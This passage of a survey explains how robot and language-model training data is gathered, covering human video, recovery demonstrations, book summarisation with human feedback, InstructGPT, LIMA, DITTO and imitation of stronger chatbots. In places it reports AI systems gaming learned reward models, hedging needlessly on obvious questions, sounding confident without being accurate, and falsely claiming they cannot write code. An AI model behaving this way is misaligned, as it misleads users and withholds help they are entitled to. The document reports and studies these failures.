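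The simpler alternative is to retarget the human hand's movements, but small errors can ruin a grasp. In a simulated copy of the scene, the robot completed the task 35% of the time when it replayed retargeted commands and 70% of the time when it replayed the network's commands.

On four pick-and-place tasks, a policy trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task succeeded in 47% of trials, and one trained on 50 converted videos per task succeeded in 36%. With 100 videos per task, success rose to 52%. Filming those videos took 1.9 person-hours, compared with 5.3 person-hours for teleoperation. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations and 50 videos per task succeeded in 71% of trials.

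The videos could also teach tasks that nobody had teleoperated. The team filmed seven of these, including pouring, brushing and putting an apple in an air fryer. Adding the videos to the training data raised the average success rate on these tasks across two robots from 2% to 60%. Three of the tasks need both hands, although every teleoperated demonstration had used one arm. One robot never completed the air fryer task, because its long fingers did not fit between the handle and the machine.

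The person-hours exclude the data and computing needed to convert videos. The team trained the conversion networks on 8.8 hours of teleoperated recordings from three robots. Converting a 15-second video took almost 12 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI processor, and cost about $0.58 at the rental price that Wang and colleagues assumed.

Human speed can also be a disadvantage. The people in the videos moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot. When the team slowed the videos to the robot's usual speed before conversion, success on the four basic tasks rose from 76% to 86%. When the videos ran at twice the robot's usual speed, success fell to 57%.

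Real2Sem2Real needs only one video per task. Strong and colleagues film a person putting a mug on a coffee machine, for example, and scan both objects with a phone. They generate 3D models of other mugs and machines from photographs. To place a new mug correctly, the software has to find the part of the new machine that corresponds to the original's tray. Matching only the overall shape could put the mug in the wrong place. After about 25 minutes of preparation, the system can generate more than 2,000 robot demonstrations in about two hours. In nearly 2,000 trials with two real robots, policies trained on these demonstrations matched or beat policies trained on two hours of teleoperation. The method especially reduces the work of adding new objects, because a new mug takes a photograph instead of another recording session.

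### Thousands of hours of ordinary video

Much more video comes from people wearing cameras during everyday activities. These recordings cover many rooms and objects but seldom show the exact task a robot has to learn. *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them for pretraining.

Their method first learns its own description of movement. One network takes two nearby frames of a video and summarises the change between them in 32 numbers. A second network must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and these numbers. It can do this well only if the numbers capture what moved, so they can serve as a rough substitute for robot commands. The team trained both networks on 23,300 hours of video.

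The robot's policy then learned to predict these numbers from up to 5,000 hours of selected video. It next trained on 250 hours of recordings from the real robot, and finally on 50 demonstrations of each test task. The team varied only the amount of selected video and how they labelled it. The table gives the average success on three real tasks.

| How the video was labelled | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
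|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured hand movements | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| An earlier method of describing changes between frames | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| LAPT-Scale | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

Giving the policy more training on robot data instead, with the same amount of computing, did not help. It succeeded in 53% of trials.

The policy trained on labels based on hand movements did best with 3,000 hours of video, and with 5,000 hours it did no better than with none. Xiang and colleagues suggest that hand-tracking software makes mistakes when a hand is partly hidden or the camera moves, and that the policy learns to reproduce these mistakes. Chance may also have played a part, since each figure comes from 60 trials and the results for single tasks varied widely. On the cup task, the same policy scored 50%, then 100%, then 40% as the amount of video increased. The steady rise with LAPT-Scale's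 own labels is more convincing, but the study used only one robot.

Human video may be most useful when a robot meets unfamiliar conditions. On four harder tasks, LAPT-Scale and π0.5 both succeeded in 85% of trials under the conditions they had trained on. When the team changed the objects' positions, the lighting or the background, LAPT-Scale still succeeded in 70% to 75% of trials, while π0.5 fell to 40% to 50%. The two models differ in more than their use of human video, so the video may not account for the whole gap.

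### Recording how to recover

Developers can also get more out of each hour of teleoperation by recording recoveries from errors. Operators usually try to give clean demonstrations, which leaves household robots with the same gap in their training as ALVINN, the van trained without examples of a driver returning to the middle of the road. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, and found a recovery from an error in fewer than 4% of the episodes.

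RaC starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. The robot attempts the task while an operator watches, and the operator takes over when it is about to fail. This idea comes from DAgger, but RaC's operators follow two additional rules. They first move the robot back to a familiar position, then show how to complete the step. The attempt then ends, even if later steps remain, because otherwise the data would include later steps that begin from positions the robot might never have reached by itself.

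Going back after a failed step undoes some progress, but it is often much easier to learn than the step itself. A robot must be precise to put a hanger into a collar, but it can try again from many positions above the shirt. Being able to retry helps more in long tasks, which have more steps that can fail.

For example, hanging up a shirt takes five steps in these experiments. If a robot succeeds at each step 60% of the time and gets one attempt, it completes the whole task 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time. If it can always recover and gets three attempts at each step, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 94%, and its chance of completing all five to 72%. Real attempts are not independent, and a robot may repeat the same mistake, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in practice.

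With five hours of data, the RaC policy hung up the shirt in 78% of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours. At $290 an hour, the data for this one chore would cost about $1,450 with RaC and $26,000 with ALOHA Unleashed. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different robots and policies. Hu, Wu and their team estimated that, on their own robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. RaC also did better than having the operator continue the task from the point where it had gone wrong.

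### Robots that learn from their own attempts

RaC includes a simple form of practice. Whenever the robot finishes the task without help, the system adds the whole attempt to the training data. These recordings do not count towards the five hours, although somebody still has to watch the robot.

A robot could in principle practise alone for much longer, as the simulated cars in self-play did. But a simulator can reset everything instantly, while a real robot that has hung up a shirt needs a person or another policy to take it down. Sato and colleagues note that letting real robots collect their own data increases output but still occupies the hardware. The robot also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A program can check the position of every object in a simulator, but a camera in a kitchen may not show whether a lid is properly sealed.

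Practice also requires a reasonable starting policy, as in Montezuma's Revenge. A robot that never gets the hanger into the collar produces no successful attempts to copy, so it still needs demonstrations to get started.

### When forty demonstrations are enough

A robot that has to do only a few things may not need much data. OpenHLM's humanoid learned eight tasks from 40 teleoperated demonstrations each and averaged 89% task progress. This measure gives credit for partly completed tasks, so the robot finished whole tasks less often than 89% may suggest. The team tested each task only five times.

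For another four tasks, a set of 40 demonstrations contained about 21 minutes of movement on average. The operators worked longer than that, because they also had to reset the scene and wait when the robot overheated. At the prices Wang and colleagues used, 40 half-minute demonstrations cost about $97 to teleoperate and $40 to generate in a simulator. Saving $57 would hardly justify setting up a simulator for one task, but the saving across 300 tasks would be about $17,000, before counting different objects and rooms.

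The OpenHLM team also found that operators do not always have to demonstrate the whole task. For the same four tasks, they recorded only the handling, with the robot's feet in place, which reduced the recorded time to 13 minutes per task. The robot had already learned to walk from the other eight tasks. Adding these shorter demonstrations raised its progress on the four tasks from 33% to 87%, close to the 94% it reached with full demonstrations.

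Recording with the hand-held grippers took only seven minutes per task. These recordings worked as well as the shorter teleoperated demonstrations on three tasks, which combined familiar movements with new objects and instructions. They failed on the fourth, pouring, because the robot had not learned from its other tasks how to tilt a container. The team suspects that the grippers and cameras differed too much from the robot's own, and that more data might help.

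Forty demonstrations were enough partly because the team began with π0.5, a policy that had already learned from recordings of other robots, none of them humanoid. On four of the tasks, this policy made 91% of the possible progress. A network with the same design that had been pretrained only on images and text made 60%, and one with no pretraining made 42%. The network pretrained on images and text grasped less reliably and rarely recovered after a failed grasp. π0.5 usually detected that it had missed and tried again, a behavior it had learned from robots with different bodies.

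## Book summaries: a demonstration that takes thirteen hours

Summarising a novel is not difficult for a good reader, but it takes a long time. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The people they hired took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write the summary.

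Asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations would not have saved much of this time. A person can watch two backflips in a few seconds, but they have to know a novel to judge which of two summaries describes it better. Someone who reads for 12 hours and compares for ten minutes saves less than an hour over writing a summary. One reader could compare many summaries of the same book, but the data would then cover few books. Online study guides offer ready-made summaries, but typically of only a few hundred well-known titles.

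### Summaries of summaries

The team therefore divided the task into pieces small enough for a person to demonstrate or judge in minutes:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. An average book gives about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also receives its summaries of earlier passages, so that it has some idea of what has happened so far.
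3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the result. About 20 summaries now cover the book.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time, and the model summarises them again. This usually takes two more levels, until a single summary is left.

Splitting also suited the model, a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

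Labellers supervised single steps of this process. They read what the model had received, either a passage or a string of summaries, and then wrote a summary or chose the better of two the model had written. The team trained the model to imitate the written summaries, trained a reward model on the choices, and then used the reward model to improve the summarising model by RL. Reading and summarising a whole book takes more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks, so in the time labellers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

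The team began training on the opening passages of books before moving up to the joint summaries, because a labeller can do little with a string of bad summaries. Each new version of the model also changed the inputs for every level above the first, which is another case of distribution shift. The team generally found that more training on passages improved the summaries one level up.

Wu and colleagues chose books to test the more general idea that people can supervise a task too big for them if models have already done its smaller parts. Their example of such a task is summarising an entire field of research.

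### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. The books had to be new because the model could draw on text it had seen in training. When the team gave it a Harry Potter book with many of the names changed, it still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

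Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. If each of four levels keeps 90% of what matters in its input, the final summary keeps only about 66% (0.9⁴). The labellers could not catch inherited mistakes during training, because they judged each summary only against its direct input. If a passage summary blames the wrong character for a murder, a higher-level summary that repeats the accusation counts as accurate.

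More training at the higher levels did not solve this. Models trained only on the first group of passages and its joint summary did about as well as models trained at every level. The last model trained at every level was worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why or rule out a bug. Poor inputs may have contributed, since labellers agreed less often about summaries of incoherent text.

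Splitting a book also loses information that no single passage contains. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery may look too trivial to mention until the last chapter. Resentment can build up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, although together they form a main theme of the book.

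Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters. They also found summaries that left out the essence of a book, including a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Non-fiction was easier overall, and all six non-fiction books in the test were among the 11 whose summaries received the highest average ratings.

### Demonstrations and comparisons by the hour

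The largest RL model beat the largest clone on whole books, but it had also learned from much more data. An earlier OpenAI project left a similar doubt. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and their RL models wrote better summaries than the human-written ones in the data. But those human summaries were the short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") notes that people add to their Reddit posts. These are often poor summaries, as Wu and colleagues note, so a clone trained on them is easy to beat.

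For a fairer test, Wu's team had the same trained labellers produce both kinds of data. To save time, they used only the opening passages of books and a smaller model. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, with 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 4 to summarise it. Choosing between two summaries took about 1.5 minutes after the reading. Labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, so one reading served three comparisons, and the measured average fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

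At these speeds, the four datasets in the test took the following amounts of human time:

| Training data | Method | Human hours | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | Cloning | 1,080 | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | RL | 690 | About the same as the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | Cloning | 2,170 | |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | RL | 1,380 | Clearly better than the row above |

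In the smaller pair, a comparison was worth about as much as a demonstration, but RL still saved over a third of the labour because comparisons are quicker to make. In the larger pair, each comparison was worth more than a demonstration. A team that already had 10,000 demonstrations could get a better model by spending 300 hours on 10,000 comparisons than by spending 1,080 hours on another 10,000 demonstrations.

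Both RL policies started as clones, so the test does not show what comparisons could do without demonstrations. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons are more efficient than demonstrations once the model passes a certain quality. This makes sense, because a labeller choosing between two garbled summaries can't teach the model much about good ones. Demonstrations played a similar part in Montezuma's Revenge.

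### How less than one bit can teach more than a paragraph

The result is surprising because a comparison contains so little information. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Comparing three summaries in pairs yields even less per choice. If a consistent labeller prefers A to B and B to C, they will also prefer A to C, so the third answer adds nothing. Three summaries can be ranked in six ways, so the three comparisons together carry at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, or 0.86 bits each. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a written summary of 128 tokens could in principle carry about 2,000 bits.

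But most of those bits concern wording. Suppose a labeller writes "The storm sinks the captain's ship." Cloning that sentence also lowers the probability of "The captain's ship goes down in a storm", which is just as good. A comparison records only which of two summaries was better, not how the labeller would have phrased the summary.

Comparisons also provide feedback on the model's own mistakes. A competent labeller never mixes up two characters when writing a demonstration, so the demonstrations contain no example of this mistake being rejected. When the model mixes them up in one of two summaries, the labeller can choose the other. DAgger has the same advantage over plain cloning.

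As in the backflip study, the reward model then scores the policy's practice, which in Wu's project could include up to 200,000 tasks in a single RL run. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and its scores cannot add to that information, so it is not obvious why training a reward model first should work better than training the policy directly on the comparisons.

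### Why judging can be easier to learn than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined this puzzle. The direct method they studied is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the policy as its own reward model. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is the policy before this training and β is a constant. With β = 1, an answer whose probability has doubled scores 0.69 and one whose probability has halved scores −0.69. By the formula from the backflip study, the model then predicts that people prefer the first answer with probability 0.8. DPO adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the comparisons.

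Swamy's team proved that DPO and RL with a separate reward model reach the same policy, regardless of the number of comparisons, if both methods can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the best solution.

In practice, the separate reward model helped. The team used both methods to train models on the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon's project, starting from the same clone. In the second method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The training was otherwise the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only part of the data.

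Swamy and colleagues argue that learning to judge summaries takes less data than learning to write them. They compare this to a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. If the reward model learns a simple rule from the comparisons, RL only has to look for a policy that does well under that rule, whereas DPO has to search among all possible policies. Ng and Russell made a related argument for IRL, that a reward is a shorter description of behaviour than a policy.

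The team's experiments support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is relatively simple. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the results, so more practice does not explain the gap.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) uses a theorem from other work to state the argument mathematically. When experts solve a task in different ways, the shortfall from imitating them shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. A learned judge's error can shrink in proportion to 1/n. Cutting the error to a tenth would then take about ten times as much data for the judge, but at least a hundred times as much for the imitator. The imitator's disadvantage grows with the variety among the experts, and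 people vary in how they word a summary.

### When the advantage disappears

If this explanation is right, a separate reward model should not help when judging is as hard as writing. In the first of two tests of this, Swamy and colleagues limited the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. The improvement shrank to about one percentage point.

They then went back to longer summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular reference summary. A judge needs the reference text to predict this score accurately, and a writer that has the text can copy it. The separate reward model did not improve the results here either.

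The advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because they would eventually show the policy what to write in every situation. The experiments had far too few comparisons for this to happen.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of the explanation. It proves that a policy that acts as its own judge, as in DPO, can learn to judge answers without learning the harder skill of writing them. For example, if training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to two in a trillion and lowers that of a wrong one, the policy ranks the two correctly but will almost never write the correct one. Such a policy usually judges less accurately than a separate reward model, and Swamy's team took this as a sign that it has to learn to write.

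Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a puzzle in which the goal is to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A small language model learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than a separate reward model, yet it could not produce any correct routes. They suggest that language models used to score answers in this way do worse on ordinary text because they rely too much on particular words. Training can raise the score of one answer without raising that of a paraphrase. This weakens one piece of Swamy's evidence, but the puzzle is still a clear case of a model that can recognize correct answers without being able to produce them.

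A judge that is easy to learn may still be unreliable. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the highest-scoring of many candidates brings only half the improvement that a perfect judge would. Harder optimisation against a fixed reward model can lower true quality, as it did in some of the Atari games. Wu's team penalised the policy for drifting too far from the clone, but at one point the policy still became strongly biased towards summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects".

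### Reading the whole book at once

By 2026, models could summarise a novel without splitting it. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the full text of 150 novels, the longest of which had 488,101 tokens. Splitting is still useful when a book is too long to fit in a model's input. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two common methods: merging summaries level by level, as Wu's team did, and updating a running summary after each passage. A system can also process less text by retrieving only the relevant passages, but in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), a system that did this answered questions about novels less accurately than leading models given the whole text.

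Hicke and colleagues compared the models' summaries with plot summaries people wrote for Wikipedia. They matched each sentence to the chapters it describes and counted the chapters that no sentence covered. The human summaries skipped 22% of chapters, GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and the other seven models between 29% and 45%. The models' percentages are higher than they would be with the full text alone, because half of their summaries came from prompts that gave only the title and author. The models skipped 27% of chapters on average with the full text and 42% without it.

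Most of the models also wrote more about endings than the Wikipedia authors did, and the difference was larger when the models had the full text. This emphasis doesn't necessarily make a summary bad. In 2021, by contrast, Wu's labellers complained that the model concentrated on the early parts of books.

Quality ratings also show a remaining gap between human and model summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries of several kinds of text, including very long documents, on scales from 1 to 5. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. Summaries by GPT and Claude models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones for coherence. Missing or wrong details in fluent writing are hard for a judge to catch, because a person cannot check them without knowing the source.

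Judging a summary of a new novel therefore still takes about as much reading as it did in 2021, unless somebody has already done the work. Hicke's team could reuse Wikipedia's plot summaries, but still needed two experts to match sentences to chapters in four of the novels, to test whether a model could do the rest. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can spot false statements in summaries of novels, 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature prepared the correct summaries. One person drafted the summary of each section and two others revised it.

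Models can take over some of the judging, but in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), models that read a whole book in one go gave ratings that agreed poorly with those of human readers. The books were up to 128,000 tokens long, and the models rated the books themselves, which is more subjective than checking a summary.

Some researchers now check summaries by splitting up the book. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) cuts 16 novels into passages of about 4,000 tokens and organises the key facts of each from general to specific. An evaluator can then look for these facts in a summary without reading the novel. But resentment that builds up over 30 chapters may not be a key fact in any one passage, so a summary could leave it out and still pass.

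## Chat assistants: too many conversations to demonstrate

Answering a chat user's question usually takes far less time than summarising a novel, but users make so many kinds of requests that developers cannot list them in advance. People ask assistants to cancel a subscription, write rap lyrics, explain a piece of code or compare hydrogen with helium.

Conversations also branch. If every answer can lead to ten clearly different follow-ups, one opening question has 1,000 possible continuations after three more turns, and a person who writes out one conversation demonstrates only one of them. Some answers have to be written by an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer. Others have no single best form, since two good writers would decline the same invitation in different words.

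### Plenty of text, but few examples of an assistant

Pretraining is itself a kind of behavioural cloning of human-written text, but little of that text shows someone following a stranger's instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more writing exercises. When they asked what a list in some code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. A web page might well continue like that, but neither response helps the person who asked.

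The team, at OpenAI, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers to about 13,000 of them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers by the team's models to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model practised on about 31,000 prompts from customers, and RL adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. This step used no human labels.

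The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. Including those held out for validation, they totaled about 620,000 tokens, the length of four or five novels. GPT-3's pretraining had used nearly half a million times as much text.

GPT-3 did not follow direct instructions well, so customers rarely gave it any, and the contractors had to invent tasks for the first demonstrations. In 2021, OpenAI put a model trained on this early data online, and customers' requests to such models then supplied most of the prompts for the later steps.

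The contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted. They skipped very unclear requests and generally skipped those that needed expertise they lacked. When two of them judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time.

### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 rankings therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

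These comparisons overlap even more than those between three book summaries. A full ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per comparison. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less computing, because the reward model had to score each answer only once.

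The reward model used the same formula as the backflip reward model, with whole answers in place of clips. The team shifted its scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. During RL, they penalised the policy for diverging from the clone. They also mixed in some pretraining text, because RL alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

### How much the rankings added

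Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time, and to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The 73% does not measure the value of comparisons by themselves. InstructGPT had learned from the demonstrations as well as the rankings, and the prompts came from different sources:

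| Training step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| RL without labels | 0 | 31,144 |

The main test used customers' prompts. Only 11% of the clone's training prompts came from customers, compared with 80% of the prompts used for the rankings, so some of InstructGPT's advantage may come from training on more relevant prompts. The experiments with book summaries give a fairer idea of how much comparisons improve a model per hour of work.

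Demonstrations worked better when they were relevant to what customers asked for. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying a review as positive or negative. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

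InstructGPT also followed some instructions that its training had barely covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, but the model wrote a story in French about a frog. It still often answered prompts in other languages in English. Ouyang and colleagues thought this kind of generalisation was important because it would cost too much to pay people to supervise every task.

It did worse on questions that rest on a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state. The team suspects that the training data contained too few such questions. It also hedged when the answer was obvious. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The labellers had been told to reward answers that admit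 uncertainty, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging.

### Demonstrators who know different things

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it described a different way to demonstrate conversations, in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages with suggestions from a model. OpenAI also warned that demonstrations can mislead a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows.

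A trainer who lives in a small town may correctly name its mayor. If the model has never seen the name, cloning the answer teaches it to name a mayor whether or not it knows who the mayor is. If the trainer instead says they don't know something that the model does know, cloning teaches the model to withhold a correct answer. A similar mismatch in knowledge arises when a driver demonstrates braking for a siren that the policy cannot hear.

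Comparing answers can help. If one of the model's answers gives the wrong name for a mayor and another is "I don't know", a labeller can prefer the second, but only if they know the mayor's name or look it up.

### The case for a thousand examples

Better demonstrations might have made InstructGPT's rankings unnecessary. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without comparisons or RL. In a test with 300 prompts, people judged LIMA's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 43% of the time.

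The team explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples could be enough, provided the prompts are varied and the answers are consistent in style.

The results for longer conversations support this. When LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, it often lost track of the conversation after a few turns. Adding 30 demonstrated conversations to its training raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples cannot cover many of the ways a conversation can go, so the model must have learned something more general about how to continue one.

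Zhou and colleagues also pointed out that good examples take much mental effort to write, which makes the method hard to scale. LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, and an unlucky choice of words or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer. Even if only one in 200 conversations went wrong, a company with ten million conversations a day would have 50,000 bad ones daily.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) questions what such preference tests measure. It compares a smaller model, Llama-3 8B, trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models mostly got more answers right. But when GPT-4o compared the answers to the mathematics problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's more often, even though many of them were wrong. A thousand examples can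 therefore be enough to make an assistant's answers appealing without making them reliable.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip study and worked on InstructGPT, argued in his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RL from human feedback mattered little to companies' income at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and other quick fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RL to become more important later.

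LIMA's lack of robustness is stronger evidence against "nearly as well" than InstructGPT's 73% preference rate, because a company has to answer for its assistant's worst replies as well as its typical ones. The preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers are. A customer may prefer the clearer of two emails but be willing to send either.

### Four emails or five hundred comparisons

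For some purposes, a handful of demonstrations takes less effort than the alternatives. An assistant trained on many people's judgements tends to write in a generic style. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model one person's style with fewer than ten examples.

Their method, DITTO, first trains the model briefly to imitate the examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO treats the person's version as better than each of them. Four demonstrations with ten answers each give 40 comparisons, and nobody has to judge any of the answers. DITTO then trains the model directly on the comparisons with DPO and repeats the process with new answers. It also includes some comparisons between the person's version and older answers, and some that count answers from later versions of the model as better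 than those from earlier ones. T-REX used a similar assumption when it ranked a learning agent's recordings by date.

Sixteen people tested DITTO on emails. Each chose four kinds of email and wrote two examples for each of two kinds, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they wished. They then compared emails of the other two kinds without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
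|---|---|
| DITTO | 69% |
| Cloning the four examples | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the person had refined | 47% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance on style | 27% |

Many participants were doctoral students who were used to prompting language models, yet they did better by showing what they wanted than by describing it.

One author then judged 500 pairs of emails to find out how many comparisons would replace four demonstrations. Comparisons between the original model's emails never matched the demonstrations, because none of those emails were close to the author's style. Even when the model was first trained to imitate the four demonstrations, it needed more than 500 comparisons to match DITTO. Comparisons failed in Montezuma's Revenge for a similar reason.

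This last test involved only one person, and each result came from 20 pairs of emails. It also does not show that four demonstrations can create an assistant, because DITTO starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Clones of the raw pretrained version won only about 10% of comparisons against it. Training on one person's style also made some of the models reply, when asked to write a program, that they had no idea how to write code.

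### Copying a stronger chatbot

Models can also write the demonstrations. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and used GPT-3 to generate more tasks and their answers. A program then removed near-duplicates and unusable examples, leaving about 52,000 instructions. GPT-3 fine-tuned on this data followed instructions almost as well as an early version of InstructGPT. Since GPT-3 wrote its own demonstrations, they could contain little that it had not already learned. They mainly trained it to respond to instructions by carrying them out.

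Other teams instead collected answers from a stronger model, ChatGPT, and trained smaller open models to imitate them. The developers of Vicuna, one of these models, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this approach with different amounts of data and different base models. Human raters found the imitations competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the collected answers did not cover well, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

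A small model that copies thousands of precise answers from a model with more knowledge learns to give precise answers even when it has to guess. The trainer who names a mayor has the same effect. Collecting more copied answers is also a poor fix for a general assistant, because the data would have to cover almost everything users might ask.

Later work has shown that copying can transfer ability when the demonstrations include the working. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. Most were worked solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with those that reached the wrong answer filtered out. One fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems from a US school mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained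 by RL on checkable answers instead.

This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that copying fails mainly outside the tasks the data covers. A worked solution also gives the smaller model steps it can reuse on other problems, whereas learning who is mayor of one town doesn't help it name the mayor of another. The base models of 2025 were much stronger than those of 2023. Copying still requires a stronger model to copy, so it cannot explain how the strongest model got its abilities.

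### Better than a flawed demonstrator

As assistants take on harder work, people find it harder to write correct demonstrations and to judge answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, simulated this by having small language models (2 or 7 billion parameters) supervise larger ones (7 or 70 billion). The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. Every task had reference answers, so the researchers could measure what each kind of supervision achieved.

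The small models wrote demonstrations with many mistakes, and the larger models learned to imitate these demonstrations. On every task, the larger model outperformed the small model that supervised it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, after observing it in classification tasks.

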